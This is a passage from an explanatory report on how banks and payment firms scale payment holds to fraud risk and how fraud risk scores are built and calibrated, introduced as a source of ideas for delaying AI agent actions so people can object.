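# Risk-tiered hold durations: how banks scale payment delays to risk, and what this offers the design of AI agents

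## What a payment hold is and what a delay can achieve

A payment hold is a pause between an instruction to pay and its execution, or between money arriving in an account and the account holder being able to spend it. While the hold lasts, someone can still stop the transaction. Banks and payment processors use holds mainly against fraud. Most payments go through within seconds, but some wait for minutes, hours or days because of the amount, the payee, the history of the account or the way the customer is behaving.

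The hold length is how long a hold lasts if nobody releases or cancels the payment earlier. Payments with the same hold length form a tier. A trigger is the condition that puts a payment into a tier, such as an amount above £1,000 or a payee the customer has never paid before. An exemption lets a customer, a payee or a type of payment skip the hold. A false alarm is a legitimate payment that the bank holds as suspicious.

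Similar holds could help control AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out steps itself. An agent action is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as sending an email, paying an invoice, deleting a file or publishing a page. Agents take these actions in seconds, often with nobody watching, and some of the results are permanent. A pause before an action would give a person or a monitoring program time to object, but it would also slow down many harmless actions, a trade-off banks have faced for years.

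### The path of a transfer

Suppose a customer uses her bank's app to send £3,000 to a builder. Her bank checks her identity with a password, a fingerprint or a code, confirms that she has the money, and looks for signs of fraud. It then debits her account and sends a message through Faster Payments, the UK system for real-time transfers of up to £1 million. The builder's bank credits his account, and he can spend the money almost at once. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a paper for the London defence and security institute RUSI, reports that the system carried 5.09 billion payments worth £4.2 trillion in 2024.

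There are two places to pause this transfer. In a payer-end hold, the customer's bank accepts her instruction but does not yet send the money. Under *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates payment firms in the UK, the £3,000 should stay in her account and count towards her interest, though she cannot spend it. *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), from India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), describes a slightly different arrangement in which the bank debits the account provisionally and the payer can cancel for any reason until the time is up. In both cases the money has not left the bank, so the bank can cancel the payment in its own records without another institution's agreement.

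In a payee-end hold, the builder's bank has the money but does not let him use it. UK banks must normally make incoming money available immediately. The FCA accepts a delay where releasing the money would breach the laws on money laundering or terrorist financing, or where, for reasons outside the bank's control, its responsible officer cannot yet tell whether it would. The RBI has suggested a broader version called "shadow credit". Once an account had received more than a set amount in a year, further money would appear in it, but the holder could not use it until they satisfied the bank that the payment was genuine.

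The payer's bank is well placed to hold a payment because it knows the payer and can contact her. The payee's bank can see patterns that the payer's bank cannot, such as an account that receives money from a string of strangers and empties within the hour. A hold at the payee's bank is therefore a second line of defence if the first fails, as the RBI noted, although it preferred to start with holds at the payer's bank because they were easier to build.

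If neither the sending nor the receiving bank holds a payment, stolen money has to be traced through other accounts. Fraudsters usually direct the victim's payment to a mule account, whose holder receives stolen money, knowingly or not, and passes it on. Westmore and Owen examined £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank over eight weeks in the summer of 2024. Nearly 28% of the money received had left within 15 minutes and a further 25% within an hour. After 24 hours, less than 15% remained. Of the payments out, 57% were Faster Payments, so the victim's bank has to ask a second bank, which may find that the money has already reached a third. Nearly a fifth were debit card purchases, and about a tenth of the money was withdrawn as cash, which no bank can recall.

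These figures come from a single bank, which also funded the research, and they cover only the mules it had identified. They describe how fast money moves when nothing delays it, so they do not show that a 24-hour hold would have saved 85% of it. A mule can simply wait until the hold ends, so it helps only if somebody raises the alarm before then.

### Intruders and deceived payers

Who raises the alarm depends on the kind of fraud. In unauthorised fraud, an intruder gets card details or a log-in and pays without the customer's knowledge. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim makes the payment because a fraudster has deceived them, perhaps by posing as the police, a seller, a romantic partner or an investment adviser.

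UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, counted £703.4 million of unauthorised losses in 2025, down 5% on the year, and £576.4 million of authorised push payment (APP) losses, up 19%. The unauthorised total is larger, but most of it came from criminals using stolen card details for online purchases. Criminals who got into customers' remote banking took £104.4 million, so deceiving payers causes far greater losses by bank transfer than breaking into their accounts. The average APP case is also much larger, at about £2,300 against about £185 for unauthorised fraud. The Reserve Bank of India now considers account takeover negligible in India and attributes most payment fraud there to deception.

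A hold stops an intruder's payment once the bank reaches the real customer, who says they know nothing about it. But a customer who has been tricked into making the payment confirms it when the bank calls, sometimes while the fraudster coaches them on another line.

This is also why a hold differs from banks' other controls. An extra identity check confirms that the right person is giving the instruction, but victims of APP fraud pass it because they give the instruction themselves. A spending limit caps how much can leave the account in one payment or one day, but anything under the cap still goes immediately, and the fraudster can try again the next day.

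Refusal is closer to a hold, since both keep the money where it is, but a refusal ends the instruction and the bank needs firmer grounds for it. Respondents to the FCA's consultation also pointed out that a payer who has come to trust the fraudster may make the refused payment through another provider. A hold keeps the customer in conversation with a bank that has doubts. However, the designer of a hold must choose what happens if nobody acts. Under the RBI's shadow credit, the money would go back to the sender if the payee had not satisfied the bank after 30 days. In most payer-end schemes, inaction benefits the fraudster because the payment goes through.

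### Three uses of time

A delay can give the payer time to reconsider. Fraudsters rely on urgency and constant pressure, and the RBI argued that a pause at the payer's end breaks their psychological hold on the victim. How long the pause needs to be depends on how the victim was deceived. Someone whom a caller has frightened into moving money to a "safe account" may need only to hang up and talk to a relative, so an hour could be enough. Someone who has watched fictitious profits grow on an investment site for two months will probably feel no different after an hour. In Britain, losses are shifting towards this second kind of fraud, which short holds are probably less able to stop. According to UK Finance, losses to criminals who impersonate banks, the police and other organisations fell 12% in 2025, while investment fraud losses rose 40% to £221.5 million, the largest share of all APP losses.

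A delay can also give the bank time to investigate. Staff can question the payer, ask the payee's bank what it knows about the receiving account, or contact the police. None of this depends on the victim having second thoughts, but staff do need to reach people who can answer their questions. The useful length of the delay therefore depends more on office hours and staffing than on how long a victim needs to reconsider. A 20-minute pause at three in the morning is of little use to an investigator. UK law allows up to four business days for the investigation.

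Third, a delay gives banks time to stop the money before it moves on, which matters mainly at the payee's end. The hold has to cover the time between the payment and the first warning, plus the minutes the banks need to pass that warning along. The warning may come from the victim, from another victim who paid the same account, or from the receiving bank's own monitoring. A two-hour hold catches most of the money if victims typically notice within half an hour, but none of it if they notice only when the goods fail to arrive the following week.

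A single hold can serve all of these purposes, but it then has to last as long as the slowest one takes. People making legitimate payments have to wait that long too.

### China's 24-hour rule

The People's Bank of China's *中国人民银行关于加强支付结算管理防范电信网络新型违法犯罪有关事项的通知* (2016), a central bank notice to all banks and payment firms about telephone and online fraud, imposed a uniform delay on transfers that individuals made at cash machines. From 1 December 2016, the bank that had issued the card had to wait at least 24 hours before carrying out such a transfer, and the customer could cancel in the meantime. The machine had to display the delay and the right to cancel. The only exemption was for transfers to the customer's own accounts at the same bank. The delay was otherwise the same whatever the amount and whether or not the customer had paid the recipient before.

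The central bank had a specific pattern of fraud in mind. The People's Bank of China's *PBC Officials Answer Press Questions on Notice of the PBC* (2019) reports that nearly half the victims sent the money from cash machines, and that most of these victims used the English-language screens. The criminals had steered them to those screens so that they would not understand what they were doing.

The rule worked as intended on its first morning. A customer in Zhangjiajie, Hunan province, had mistaken an unknown caller for a friend and transferred 28,000 yuan to an account at another bank. The customer grew suspicious and hurried into a branch at about 9:35, and a teller had revoked the transfer by 9:45, according to *Telecom Fraud Intercepted on the First Day* (2016), a report by the bank itself, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC). A day earlier the money would have arrived at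 once. The hold worked here under the best conditions, because the victim saw through the trick quickly and without help.

According to the same account, customers who wanted an immediate transfer could still make one by phone, online, at the counter or at the bank's newer terminals. A fraudster could therefore avoid the delay by telling the victim to use one of these instead. Some honest customers lost the service altogether when HSBC China (2016), citing the central bank's anti-fraud requirements, stopped transfers at its machines to any account not linked to the customer's card from the day the rule took effect.

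In 2019 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, relaxed the rule. Banks may now skip the 24 hours if the machine shows the payee's partly masked name, the account number and the amount, and warns in Chinese that the transfer is immediate. Officials said that the delay had been effective at stopping fraud but had inconvenienced ordinary users, that only a few criminals still relied on cash machines, and that the machines now carried better warnings. They gave no figures for the money saved and did not separate the effect of the delay from that of the warnings or of a general shift to paying by phone. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how much fraud a day's delay prevents, but better evidence that criminals leave a channel that has become slow and that pressure to lift a uniform delay builds once they have left. In April 2026 India's central bank proposed a one-hour delay on larger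 transfers, but it had dropped the proposal by November, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026).

In the *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, 83% of adults said they would happily accept slight delays if these kept their payments secure. The question did not define "slight", and fewer people would probably have accepted a full-day delay on every payment.

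Tiered holds are meant to concentrate waiting where it does the most good. Suppose one of 1,000 payments is fraudulent. Holding every payment for 24 hours imposes 24,000 hours of waiting in total. If the bank instead releases 950 payments at once, holds 40 for an hour and holds 10 for a day, the total falls to 280 hours, and its investigators have 50 payments to review, which they might manage. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why tiering is attractive. The benefit depends entirely on whether the triggers catch the fraudulent payment. If it is among the 950 released at once, the money is gone, and the 50 customers whose payments were held have waited for nothing.

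## Fixed rules: how amount, account age and payee set the hold

The simplest triggers for a hold are facts already in the bank's records, such as the size of a payment, the age of an account, or whether the customer has paid this payee before. A rule based on these facts needs no statistical model, and anyone can read it in advance. This lets honest customers plan around the rule, but fraudsters will also learn to stay just within its limits.

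Some published rules limit how long a bank can keep customers from their money. Others set a minimum hold, so that a bank cannot release money early to someone who is in a hurry or under pressure. The table gives the main examples, including the Indian proposal that the RBI has since dropped.

| Rule | Trigger | Hold length | Who can lift it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, ordinary cheque | Any cheque paid into an established account | First $275 until the next business day, the rest until the second | The bank |
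| US, large deposit | Cheques totalling more than $6,725 in one day | Normally up to five more business days, on the excess only | The bank |
| US, new account | Account open for less than 30 days | No deadline for ordinary cheques | The bank |
| South Korea | Incoming sum of 1 million won or more | 30 minutes, at cash machines | Nobody at the machine |
| Singapore | Activation of a security token on a device | At least 12 hours, on high-risk account changes | Nobody |
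| PayPal | New seller | Up to 21 days | PayPal, usually after proof of delivery |
| Stripe | New merchant's first takings | Usually 7 to 14 days | Stripe |
| India, April 2026 proposal (dropped) | Transfer above ₹10,000 to a person or small firm | One hour | The payer, by whitelisting |
| India, November 2026 draft | Transfer above a limit the customer has chosen | Up to one hour, then rejection | A trusted person, by approving |

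### Cheques in the United States

A cheque is an instruction to the writer's bank to pay, so the bank that accepts it for deposit may not learn for several days that the writer's account is empty or the cheque is forged. If the depositor has spent the money by then, the bank may never recover it. American banks used to protect themselves by holding deposits for as long as they chose. The Expedited Funds Availability Act of 1987 limited these holds, and Regulation CC, which implements the act, sets the deadlines by which a bank must release the money.

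Suppose a customer with an established account hands a teller an ordinary $10,000 cheque on a Monday. She can spend $275 on Tuesday and another $6,450 on Wednesday, for a total of $6,725. Regulation CC treats cheques totalling more than that in one day as a large deposit, so the bank may hold the remaining $3,275 for five more business days, until Wednesday of the following week. Because the threshold applies to the day's total, bringing two $5,000 cheques instead would not shorten the hold.

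Only the amount above the threshold is held longer. Someone who deposits $6,800 waits longer for only $75, so they have little reason to keep the deposit under the threshold. Regulators adjust the threshold for inflation every five years. It was $5,000 in the original act, and without the adjustments it would have applied to smaller and smaller deposits in real terms.

Regulation CC allows the same extension when a customer redeposits a cheque that has bounced, or when the account has been repeatedly overdrawn, meaning on six banking days in the past six months, or on two if the overdraft reached $6,725. A bank may also extend the hold if it has reasonable cause to doubt that the writer's bank will pay, but it cannot base that doubt on the type of cheque or the class of person depositing it. In all these cases the extension is normally five business days, or one if the writer and the depositor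 use the same bank. A bank that wants longer must show that the extra time is reasonable. In an emergency, such as a failure of communications, the hold can last until a reasonable time after the emergency ends.

Regulation CC gives banks the most freedom to hold deposits when an account is new. For the first 30 days it sets no deadline for releasing ordinary cheques, although cash and electronic payments must still be available the next business day. For cheques that rarely bounce, such as those from the US Treasury, the bank must release the first $6,725 the next business day and the rest by the ninth business day. An account does not count as new if its holder already had another one at the same bank for at least 30 days, so the rule depends more on how long the bank has known the customer than on the age of the account.

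Criminals exploit these deadlines because a forged cheque can look good on the day the bank must release the money and bounce a few days later. On 18 June, Representative Young Kim, a California Republican, introduced the STOP Payments Fraud Act of 2026 (H.R. 9331), which would let banks hold suspicious deposits for longer. Data released with the bill put losses from cheque fraud at more than $1.3 billion in 2023 and 2024, according to *Proposed House Bill Aims to Expand Holds for Suspected Fraudulent Checks*, a client note from the law firm Holland & Knight (Gorshein, Nionakis and colleagues, 2026).

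The bill would lift the deadlines for a cheque or an incoming wire transfer if the bank reasonably suspected fraud. The provision on wires is the bigger change, because Regulation CC's existing exceptions cover only cheques. The bill leaves the maximum length of these holds to joint rules from the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Banks could also apply the new-account rules to other accounts, for up to 60 days each time, in circumstances that the regulators had identified as carrying "greater fraud risk".

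The bill would also limit how banks use these powers. A bank would need objective signs of fraud in the particular transaction, and it could not hold a wire on the grounds that the customer belonged to a broad class of people. A bank that had not sent the required written notice could not charge a fee if the hold pushed the customer into overdraft.

A customer with an established account can now usually work out the latest date a cheque's money will arrive. If the hold were based on suspicion, that date would depend on the bank's judgement, which the customer would find hard to challenge without knowing what prompted it. Gorshein and colleagues expect examiners to review how long banks hold money and why. They also expect banks and consumer groups to fight over the limits once regulators start writing the rules. The House Financial Services Committee passed the bill on 30 June. As of 24 July,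 it was awaiting a vote in the full House and would then need Senate approval.

### Cash machines in South Korea

South Korea's banks apply a much shorter hold, at the payee's end, to delay cash withdrawals by mules. From 2012, a customer who received 3 million won or more had to wait 10 minutes before withdrawing the money at a cash machine. The wait is now 30 minutes and applies to transfers of 1 million won (roughly $700) or more. The country's crypto exchanges have a separate delay.

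A ten-minute delay helps only a victim who realises the mistake almost at once and reaches the bank immediately. If Korean mules move money as fast as the Lloyds Bank mules that Westmore and Owen studied, a 30-minute wait would delay between a quarter and a half of the money. But the Lloyds mules withdrew little of it as cash, so the same rule would achieve far less in Britain than in a country where gangs send people to withdraw money from cash machines.

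The hold probably causes honest customers little trouble. Few people need that much cash within half an hour of receiving it, and those who do can go to a bank counter. This is one advantage of applying a hold only to a narrow combination of amount and channel, although a gang can still avoid it by sending sums just below 1 million won.

### Account changes in Singapore

Singapore's 12-hour wait starts with a change to the account, before anyone has tried to pay. Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines on sharing losses from phishing, a bank must block high-risk activities on an account for at least 12 hours after someone activates a digital security token, the feature of a banking app that approves log-ins and payments. These activities include adding a payee, raising a transfer limit, switching off transaction alerts and changing the customer's contact details.

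The rule follows the steps of an account takeover. An intruder who has tricked a customer into giving up her log-in details will often set up the token on his own phone, add a mule account as a payee, raise the limit and turn off the alerts so she won't notice. The twelve-hour wait delays him after he sets up the token, and the bank must alert her when the token is activated. This gives her time to see the alert even if it arrives while she is asleep.

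The RBI's April 2026 paper describes the Singapore rule more broadly than the guidelines do, listing a first transfer to a new payee among the events that start the 12-hour wait. In the guidelines, adding a payee is one of the actions the wait blocks. This difference matters for authorised push payment fraud, where a deceived customer may add a stranger as a payee from a phone she has used for years. She has not activated a new token, so the 12-hour rule does not delay her. Singapore has a separate 24-hour hold for accounts that someone is draining quickly.

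### New sellers and payment processors

Payment processors, which collect card and online payments for sellers, hold money mainly because a buyer may dispute a charge weeks after paying, for example because the goods never came. If the seller has disappeared with the money, the processor may have to cover the refund. Processors usually make new sellers wait longest because a seller with no record is the hardest to judge.

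PayPal can hold payments to a new seller for up to 21 days, but it usually releases the money about a day after delivery if the seller adds a tracking number from a carrier that PayPal recognises. Stripe typically makes its first payout to a new merchant 7 to 14 days after the first successful payment, then moves to a shorter regular schedule that depends on the country and the merchant's risk.

For sellers whose risk continues, both companies may also require a reserve, which is money held back to cover future refunds. One example in PayPal's user agreement is a rolling reserve of 10% held for 90 days. Under those terms, a merchant who takes $1,000 a day gets $900 on the normal schedule. After 90 days PayPal is holding $9,000, and each day from then on it releases the oldest $100 and withholds another $100. A reserve delays only a small part of each payment, which suits a risk that the processor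 cannot trace to any particular sale.

An honest party can do more to shorten PayPal's hold than any other in the table, because evidence that the goods have arrived can shorten it. That evidence is imperfect, since a tracking number shows that a parcel arrived but not what was in it. These terms are also private contracts, so the companies can change them more easily than a legislature can change a deadline.

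### Where India drew the line

India's central bank, the RBI, has explained in unusual detail how it chose a threshold. In its paper, the bank cites National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal figures showing that reported digital payment frauds rose from 260,000 cases worth ₹5.5 billion in 2021 to 2.8 million cases worth ₹229 billion in 2025. Most of the growth in value came by 2024, and the total barely changed in 2025.

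The paper proposed a one-hour hold at the payer's bank on transfers above ₹10,000, roughly $100. It chose that threshold because payments above it made up about 45% of reported frauds by number but 98.5% by value, and because people's small everyday transfers would not be delayed. If the same split held in 2025, victims lost an average of about ₹2,200 in each of the roughly 1.5 million cases below the threshold, and about ₹180,000 in each of the 1.3 million above it.

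The ₹10,000 threshold would also have spared most honest payments from delay. Around 2% of payments on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's main instant payment system, exceed that amount, according to Outlook Business, citing The Economic Times. With 23.66 billion UPI payments a month, that is about 470 million payments above the threshold, against roughly 105,000 reported frauds of that size. These figures suggest that about one in 4,500 large payments is fraudulent, compared with one in 180,000 smaller ones, a roughly 40-fold difference. The estimate is rough because the fraud figures cover other payment systems too and the UPI figures include payments to shops. Amount alone therefore appears to be a useful signal of fraud, but a hold based on it would still delay thousands of honest payments for each fraudulent one.

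Banks broadly accepted the proposal but wanted a higher threshold. In April, Rediff's *RBI UPI Delay Plan Gets Banker Backing* (2026) reported that they might ask for ₹25,000 or more. By mid-May they had suggested ₹25,000, according to Angel One's *Banks Support RBI Proposal for 1-Hour Digital Payment Delay* (2026), a stockbroker's summary of news reports.

In the RBI's figures, payments above ₹50,000 made up nearly 92% of the value of reported fraud, so a ₹25,000 threshold would still have covered at least that much. Raising the threshold from ₹10,000 to ₹25,000 would have left out at most 6.5% of the value, or about ₹15 billion a year at 2025 levels. The case for the lower threshold is stronger if the aim is to protect as many victims as possible, since many frauds are small and ₹15,000 is a serious loss for a poor household. Neither threshold would have helped the 55% of reported cases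 below ₹10,000. Changes to the liability rules in June 2026 provided compensation for some small frauds, which is probably a better remedy than holding billions of small payments.

### Exclusions, the whitelist and the objections

The proposed hold covered transfers to individuals, sole traders and partnerships. It excluded payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques. The RBI reasoned that banks and payment companies check merchants before accepting them, and that payment networks usually give buyers a way to reverse a disputed purchase, whereas transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard.

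The boundary between personal and merchant payments is less clear in practice. Many small shopkeepers take payments through a QR code linked to a personal savings account, as Outlook Business noted, so the rule would have treated some of their sales as transfers between individuals. Payment companies also warned that fraudsters could move to merchant payments if those stayed instant, according to Angel One.

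A payer could also have avoided the one-hour delay by whitelisting either a single urgent payment or a payee, such as a landlord paid every month. However, the RBI acknowledged that fraudsters might talk their victims into using the whitelist. A victim who will send ₹200,000 to a stranger on instruction will probably also whitelist the payment on instruction. A delay before new whitelist entries took effect would have reduced this risk, but the paper did not propose one. It did propose a 24-hour wait before vulnerable customers could change their trusted person or opt out of that safeguard.

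Bankers told Rediff that the systems behind UPI would need a different architecture, much more storage and procedures for contacting payers. If 470 million payments a month each waited an hour, an average of about 650,000 would be waiting at any moment, with more at busy times. The true number for UPI would be lower because merchant payments were exempt. One executive said a delay was technically feasible, but the industry had so far concentrated on removing friction.

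Rediff also reported the view that even a 20–30% reduction in fraud would make the change worthwhile, since the RBI had said that banks would have to compensate victims. Nobody had shown that an hour's delay would reduce fraud by that much. The 98.5% figure is the share of losses that the hold could have applied to, and it doesn't measure how many victims would have changed their minds within the hour.

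According to Outlook Business, the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, argued that a delay would not prevent investment fraud, or cases in which the payer and the holder of a mule account were working together. It also warned against copying other countries' delays because Indian users were so used to instant payment. In *Don't Build Speed Bumps on India's Digital Expressway* (2026), Rajesh Bansal, a former head of the RBI's Innovation Hub, argued that the delay treated a symptom and that the real problem was weak identity checks and mule accounts. These are good reasons to do more than impose a delay, but they do not show that a delay is useless against callers who rely on panic.

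Some large banks instead proposed asking the payer whether to go ahead. Answering "Yes" would send the money within seconds, "No" would cancel the payment, and not answering would delay it by an hour. The banks wanted this prompt only for payments with unusual features, such as a transfer at two in the morning, a first payment to someone or a payment to a newly opened account. This would hold far fewer honest payments, but a victim with a fraudster on the line will answer "Yes" and lose the delay when they most need it.

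### Customer controls in place of the hour

The RBI published draft rules on 23 November 2026 without the mandatory one-hour hold. Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) reported that the draft also left out shadow credit, which would have started once an account without extra checks had received ₹2.5 million in a year. Bankers had said this ceiling would be difficult to operate.

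Under the draft, banks would offer customers several controls, which MK describes in *RBI draft*, an article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer. Customers could cap each payment, the amount per payee and the total per day, or close a payment channel during certain hours. Their limits would override any higher limit set by the bank. A "stop switch" would block all new payments initiated by the customer, but loan instalments and existing recurring payments would continue. To turn payments back on, the customer would have to pass a check at least as strong as the one used to turn them off.

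The one-hour period remains in a voluntary safeguard. A customer can name a trusted person who must approve transfers above an amount the customer has chosen. The bank sends that person the amount and the payee's details. IANS's *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026) reports that the bank must reject the transfer if no approval comes within an hour. Under the April proposal, a payment would have gone through after an hour unless the payer cancelled it. The safeguard protects a customer who is still under the fraudster's influence, because someone else has to agree. But a legitimate payment also fails if the trusted person is asleep or on a flight.

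The April paper proposed requiring a trusted person for transfers above ₹50,000 by people aged 70 and over and people with disabilities. The November draft makes this voluntary for everyone and excludes UPI, which carries nearly 90% of online transactions, according to a banker quoted by Rediff. A fraudster could therefore tell a protected customer to pay through UPI instead, within UPI's limits.

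In the announcement that IANS quotes, the RBI said it aimed to prevent fraud by "providing customers with greater control" over their payment channels. That explains the new tools but not why the draft dropped the one-hour delay. MK reports that the RBI was acting on public feedback to its April paper, so objections from banks and UPI's operator probably played a part. The draft is open for comment until 14 December 2026. Most of it would take effect on 1 July 2027, and a wider definition of negligence by banks on 1 January.

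A mandatory hold covers even customers who have never thought about fraud. Limits and trusted persons protect only those who set them up beforehand, and a stop switch helps only a customer who already suspects something. The Business Standard editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) welcomed the draft but argued that customer controls could not deal with every kind of fraud. It cited "digital arrests", in which criminals pose as police or other officials and frighten victims into paying. These reportedly led to more than 21,900 complaints and losses above ₹6.47 billion between January and August 2026, or about ₹295,000 per complaint. Victims who believe they are dealing with the police are unlikely to use a stop switch. In a recent digital arrest case, India's Supreme Court pressed banks to identify and temporarily suspend payments that did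 not fit a customer's past behaviour, which a single threshold for every customer cannot do.

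## How risk scores are built and how they misjudge payments

To judge whether a payment fits a customer's past behaviour, a bank needs a record of that behaviour and a statistical model that uses it to give the payment a risk score. The score ranks payments by how likely they are to be fraudulent, and the model computes it in a fraction of a second, before the money moves. Cut-offs on the score then put the payment in a tier, as cut-offs on amount or account age do under a fixed rule.

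### The features of a payment

A feature is a fact about the payment that the model uses as input. For each main kind of feature, the table gives a reading that would raise the risk score and an honest payment that would produce the same reading.

| Feature | Reading that raises the score | Honest payment with the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amount against the customer's history | £3,000 from someone who rarely sends more than £200 | First instalment on a new kitchen |
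| Payee novelty | First payment to this account | Deposit to a new landlord |
| Device | A phone the customer has never used before | Replacement for a broken phone |
| Speed of transfers | Five payments in ten minutes | Paying the month's bills on payday |
| Behaviour in the session | Customer raises the limit, adds a payee and pays at once | Buying a car on a Saturday |
| Receiving account | Two weeks old, with money arriving from strangers | A new small business |

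None of these readings is strong evidence of fraud on its own. New payees and new phones are both common, but few honest customers pay a new payee from a new phone and empty the account within ten minutes.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, and a fraud model trained on the simulated payments. The model's features include the amount, the hour, whether the device and the payee are new to the payer, and the payer's history over the previous 90 days. Before a Pix transfer, the payer's bank also looks up the receiving account in a central directory, which lists the account's age, the number of payments it has settled, any fraud markers from other banks and any open reports.

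Some companies now give the model the raw history instead of such summaries. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) describe a model from the digital bank Revolut that takes in transfers, card payments, app navigation and milestones such as the first top-up. They trained it on 24 billion events but published only relative improvements, so outsiders cannot tell how much fraud it catches.

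*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results for a model in use at the payments company Ant International. The model processes up to 300 of a user's most recent payments in order, with the card, device and network details of each. In one history, a payer whose card was rejected tried a new card on the same device. After a second rejection, both the card and the device changed but the internet address stayed the same, and the third attempt succeeded 120 seconds after the first. A daily total of payments would not show this sequence.

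### Labels and training

The model learns from past payments, each labeled as fraudulent or not. For card payments, the label often comes from a chargeback, in which the cardholder disputes the payment and the card issuer takes the money back from the seller. For bank transfers, it usually comes from a victim's report. In 2025, Brazilian payers contested 0.030% of Pix payments, and banks accepted fewer than one in five of those complaints, or 0.0056% of all Pix payments. A model trained on accepted complaints predicts whether a bank will accept a complaint about a payment, which is not quite the same as whether the payment is fraudulent.

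Stripe deals with this by computing several scores. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, one score predicts fraudulent disputes and another predicts early warnings from card issuers. A third covers fraud that leads to neither, which can happen when an issuer settles a case internally and doesn't tell the card network.

Fraud is rare, which makes models hard to train to detect it. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is right 99.99% of the time. Developers therefore often give frauds extra weight in training, and Han and colleagues set the weights so that frauds and honest payments counted equally in total. Default software settings can also end training too early without warning. Zeimarani and colleagues found that in six of ten runs, a setting that ends training when results stop improving did so after ten rounds, before the model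 had learned to recognise victims' payments. They switched the setting off and trained for 200 rounds.

### From score to tier

In *Transaction risk prevention*, Stripe describes how its fraud system, Radar, scores each payment's risk from 0 to 99. By default, a score from 65 to 74 means elevated risk and 75 or more means high risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments and allows the rest, although merchants on some plans can send elevated-risk payments to staff for review. An optional control temporarily blocks more payments when a merchant is under attack. A bank could use the same cut-offs to set hold lengths, such as no hold below 65, an hour from 65 to 74 and a day from 75.

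Ant International instead intervenes in a fixed share of payments, the 0.5% with the highest scores. Between 8 June and 14 October 2026, Han and colleagues tested their new model there by randomly dividing 28.2 million transactions between it and two older models. For payments to small and medium-sized merchants, all three models were used only for scoring during the first eight weeks, so that frauds would proceed without intervention and could later be labelled. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored highest included 29.8% of those that turned out to be fraudulent, compared with 7.4% for the company's previous system, which used decision trees. Once the company began acting on the scores, the chargeback rate was 28% lower with the new model than with the previous system (95% confidence interval 11% to 42%).

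This is strong evidence that a better model can catch more fraud without disturbing more customers, although the company ran the test itself and some chargebacks had not yet arrived. But about 70% of the fraudulent payments fell outside the top 0.5%, so a tiered schedule based on this score would have let them through without a hold.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of fraud. Of 10,000 payments scored at 2%, about 200 should be fraudulent. If only 20 are, the score overstates the risk tenfold, even if it ranks every payment in the right order.

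A bank can use a ranking of payments by risk to choose which ones to review when staff can check only a fixed number, but it needs the probability of fraud to decide how long to hold a payment. For example, two £3,000 payments might each have the highest risk score of the day. On a quiet day, the top payment's probability of fraud might be 0.1%, for an expected loss of £3, which hardly justifies an hour's wait. During an attack, it might be 20%, for an expected loss of £600, which would justify a much longer hold even though the payment's rank is the same.

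Training often destroys calibration. Equal weighting, for example, trains the model as if half of all payments were fraudulent. Suppose such a model scores a payment at 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If the true rate of fraud is one in 10,000, correcting for it means dividing those odds by 9,999, which gives a probability of about 1%. The error does not matter to Ant International, which uses only the ranking, but a bank that treated 0.99 as the probability of fraud would hold the payment far too long.

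*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) measured this kind of damage on five public datasets, none of them about payments. One common remedy for rare cases is to discard examples of the common class until the two classes are the same size. On a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, this raised the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 0.8 to 39.5 percentage points, mainly because only about 50 training examples remained. Averaged over all five datasets, the usual measure of ranking quality barely changed, so a team that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

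A bank can correct the scores fairly easily by setting aside some labelled payments, comparing their scores with what happened, and adjusting the scores to fit. In Liu's tests, this adjustment cut the average gap for another rebalancing method from 6.1 to 2.1 points with little effect on the ranking.

Banks should check calibration especially near their cut-offs. Suppose a model scores a million payments and gives 5,000 of them a 50% probability of fraud, but only 80 of those 5,000 are fraudulent. Those scores are about 48 percentage points too high at the level where the bank acts on them, yet they add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the average error across all payments. Worldline, another payment processor, tells merchants that a score of 10 means a 10% probability of fraud. A merchant could test that by checking what share of payments with that score later proved fraudulent.

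### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good model raises many false alarms, because honest payments vastly outnumber frauds. Suppose that 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and that the model flags 80% of frauds and 0.5% of honest payments. Out of a million payments:

- 100 are fraudulent, and the model flags 80 of them.
- 999,900 are honest, and the model flags about 5,000 of them.

About 1 flag in 63 is right. If the bank holds every flagged payment for a day, it delays 5,000 honest customers for a chance to stop 80 frauds, while another 20 frauds go unflagged and through without delay.

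Catching more fraud hardly improves the share of flags that are right. Even if the model flagged all 100 frauds, only 1 flag in 51 would be right. Halving the false alarms would help more, making 1 flag in 32 right. A stricter second cut-off could also pick out a smaller group for a longer hold. If it caught 40 of the frauds and flagged 0.02% of honest payments, or about 200, 1 flag in 6 would be right.

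According to Stripe's *How we built it*, about 1 in 1,000 online payments is fraudulent, and Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds and lead to about 1,000 wrong blocks, so even if Radar caught every fraud, only about half its blocks would be right. In the Pix simulation, about 1 payment in 18,000 was fraudulent, and about 1 in 16 of the payments flagged for review (6.3%) came from victims. Mules passing money on made some of the other flagged payments, so not all of those were false alarms. Real performance would probably be worse, because simulated mule accounts are easier to recognise than real ones.

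### Large, unusual and ordinary-looking payments

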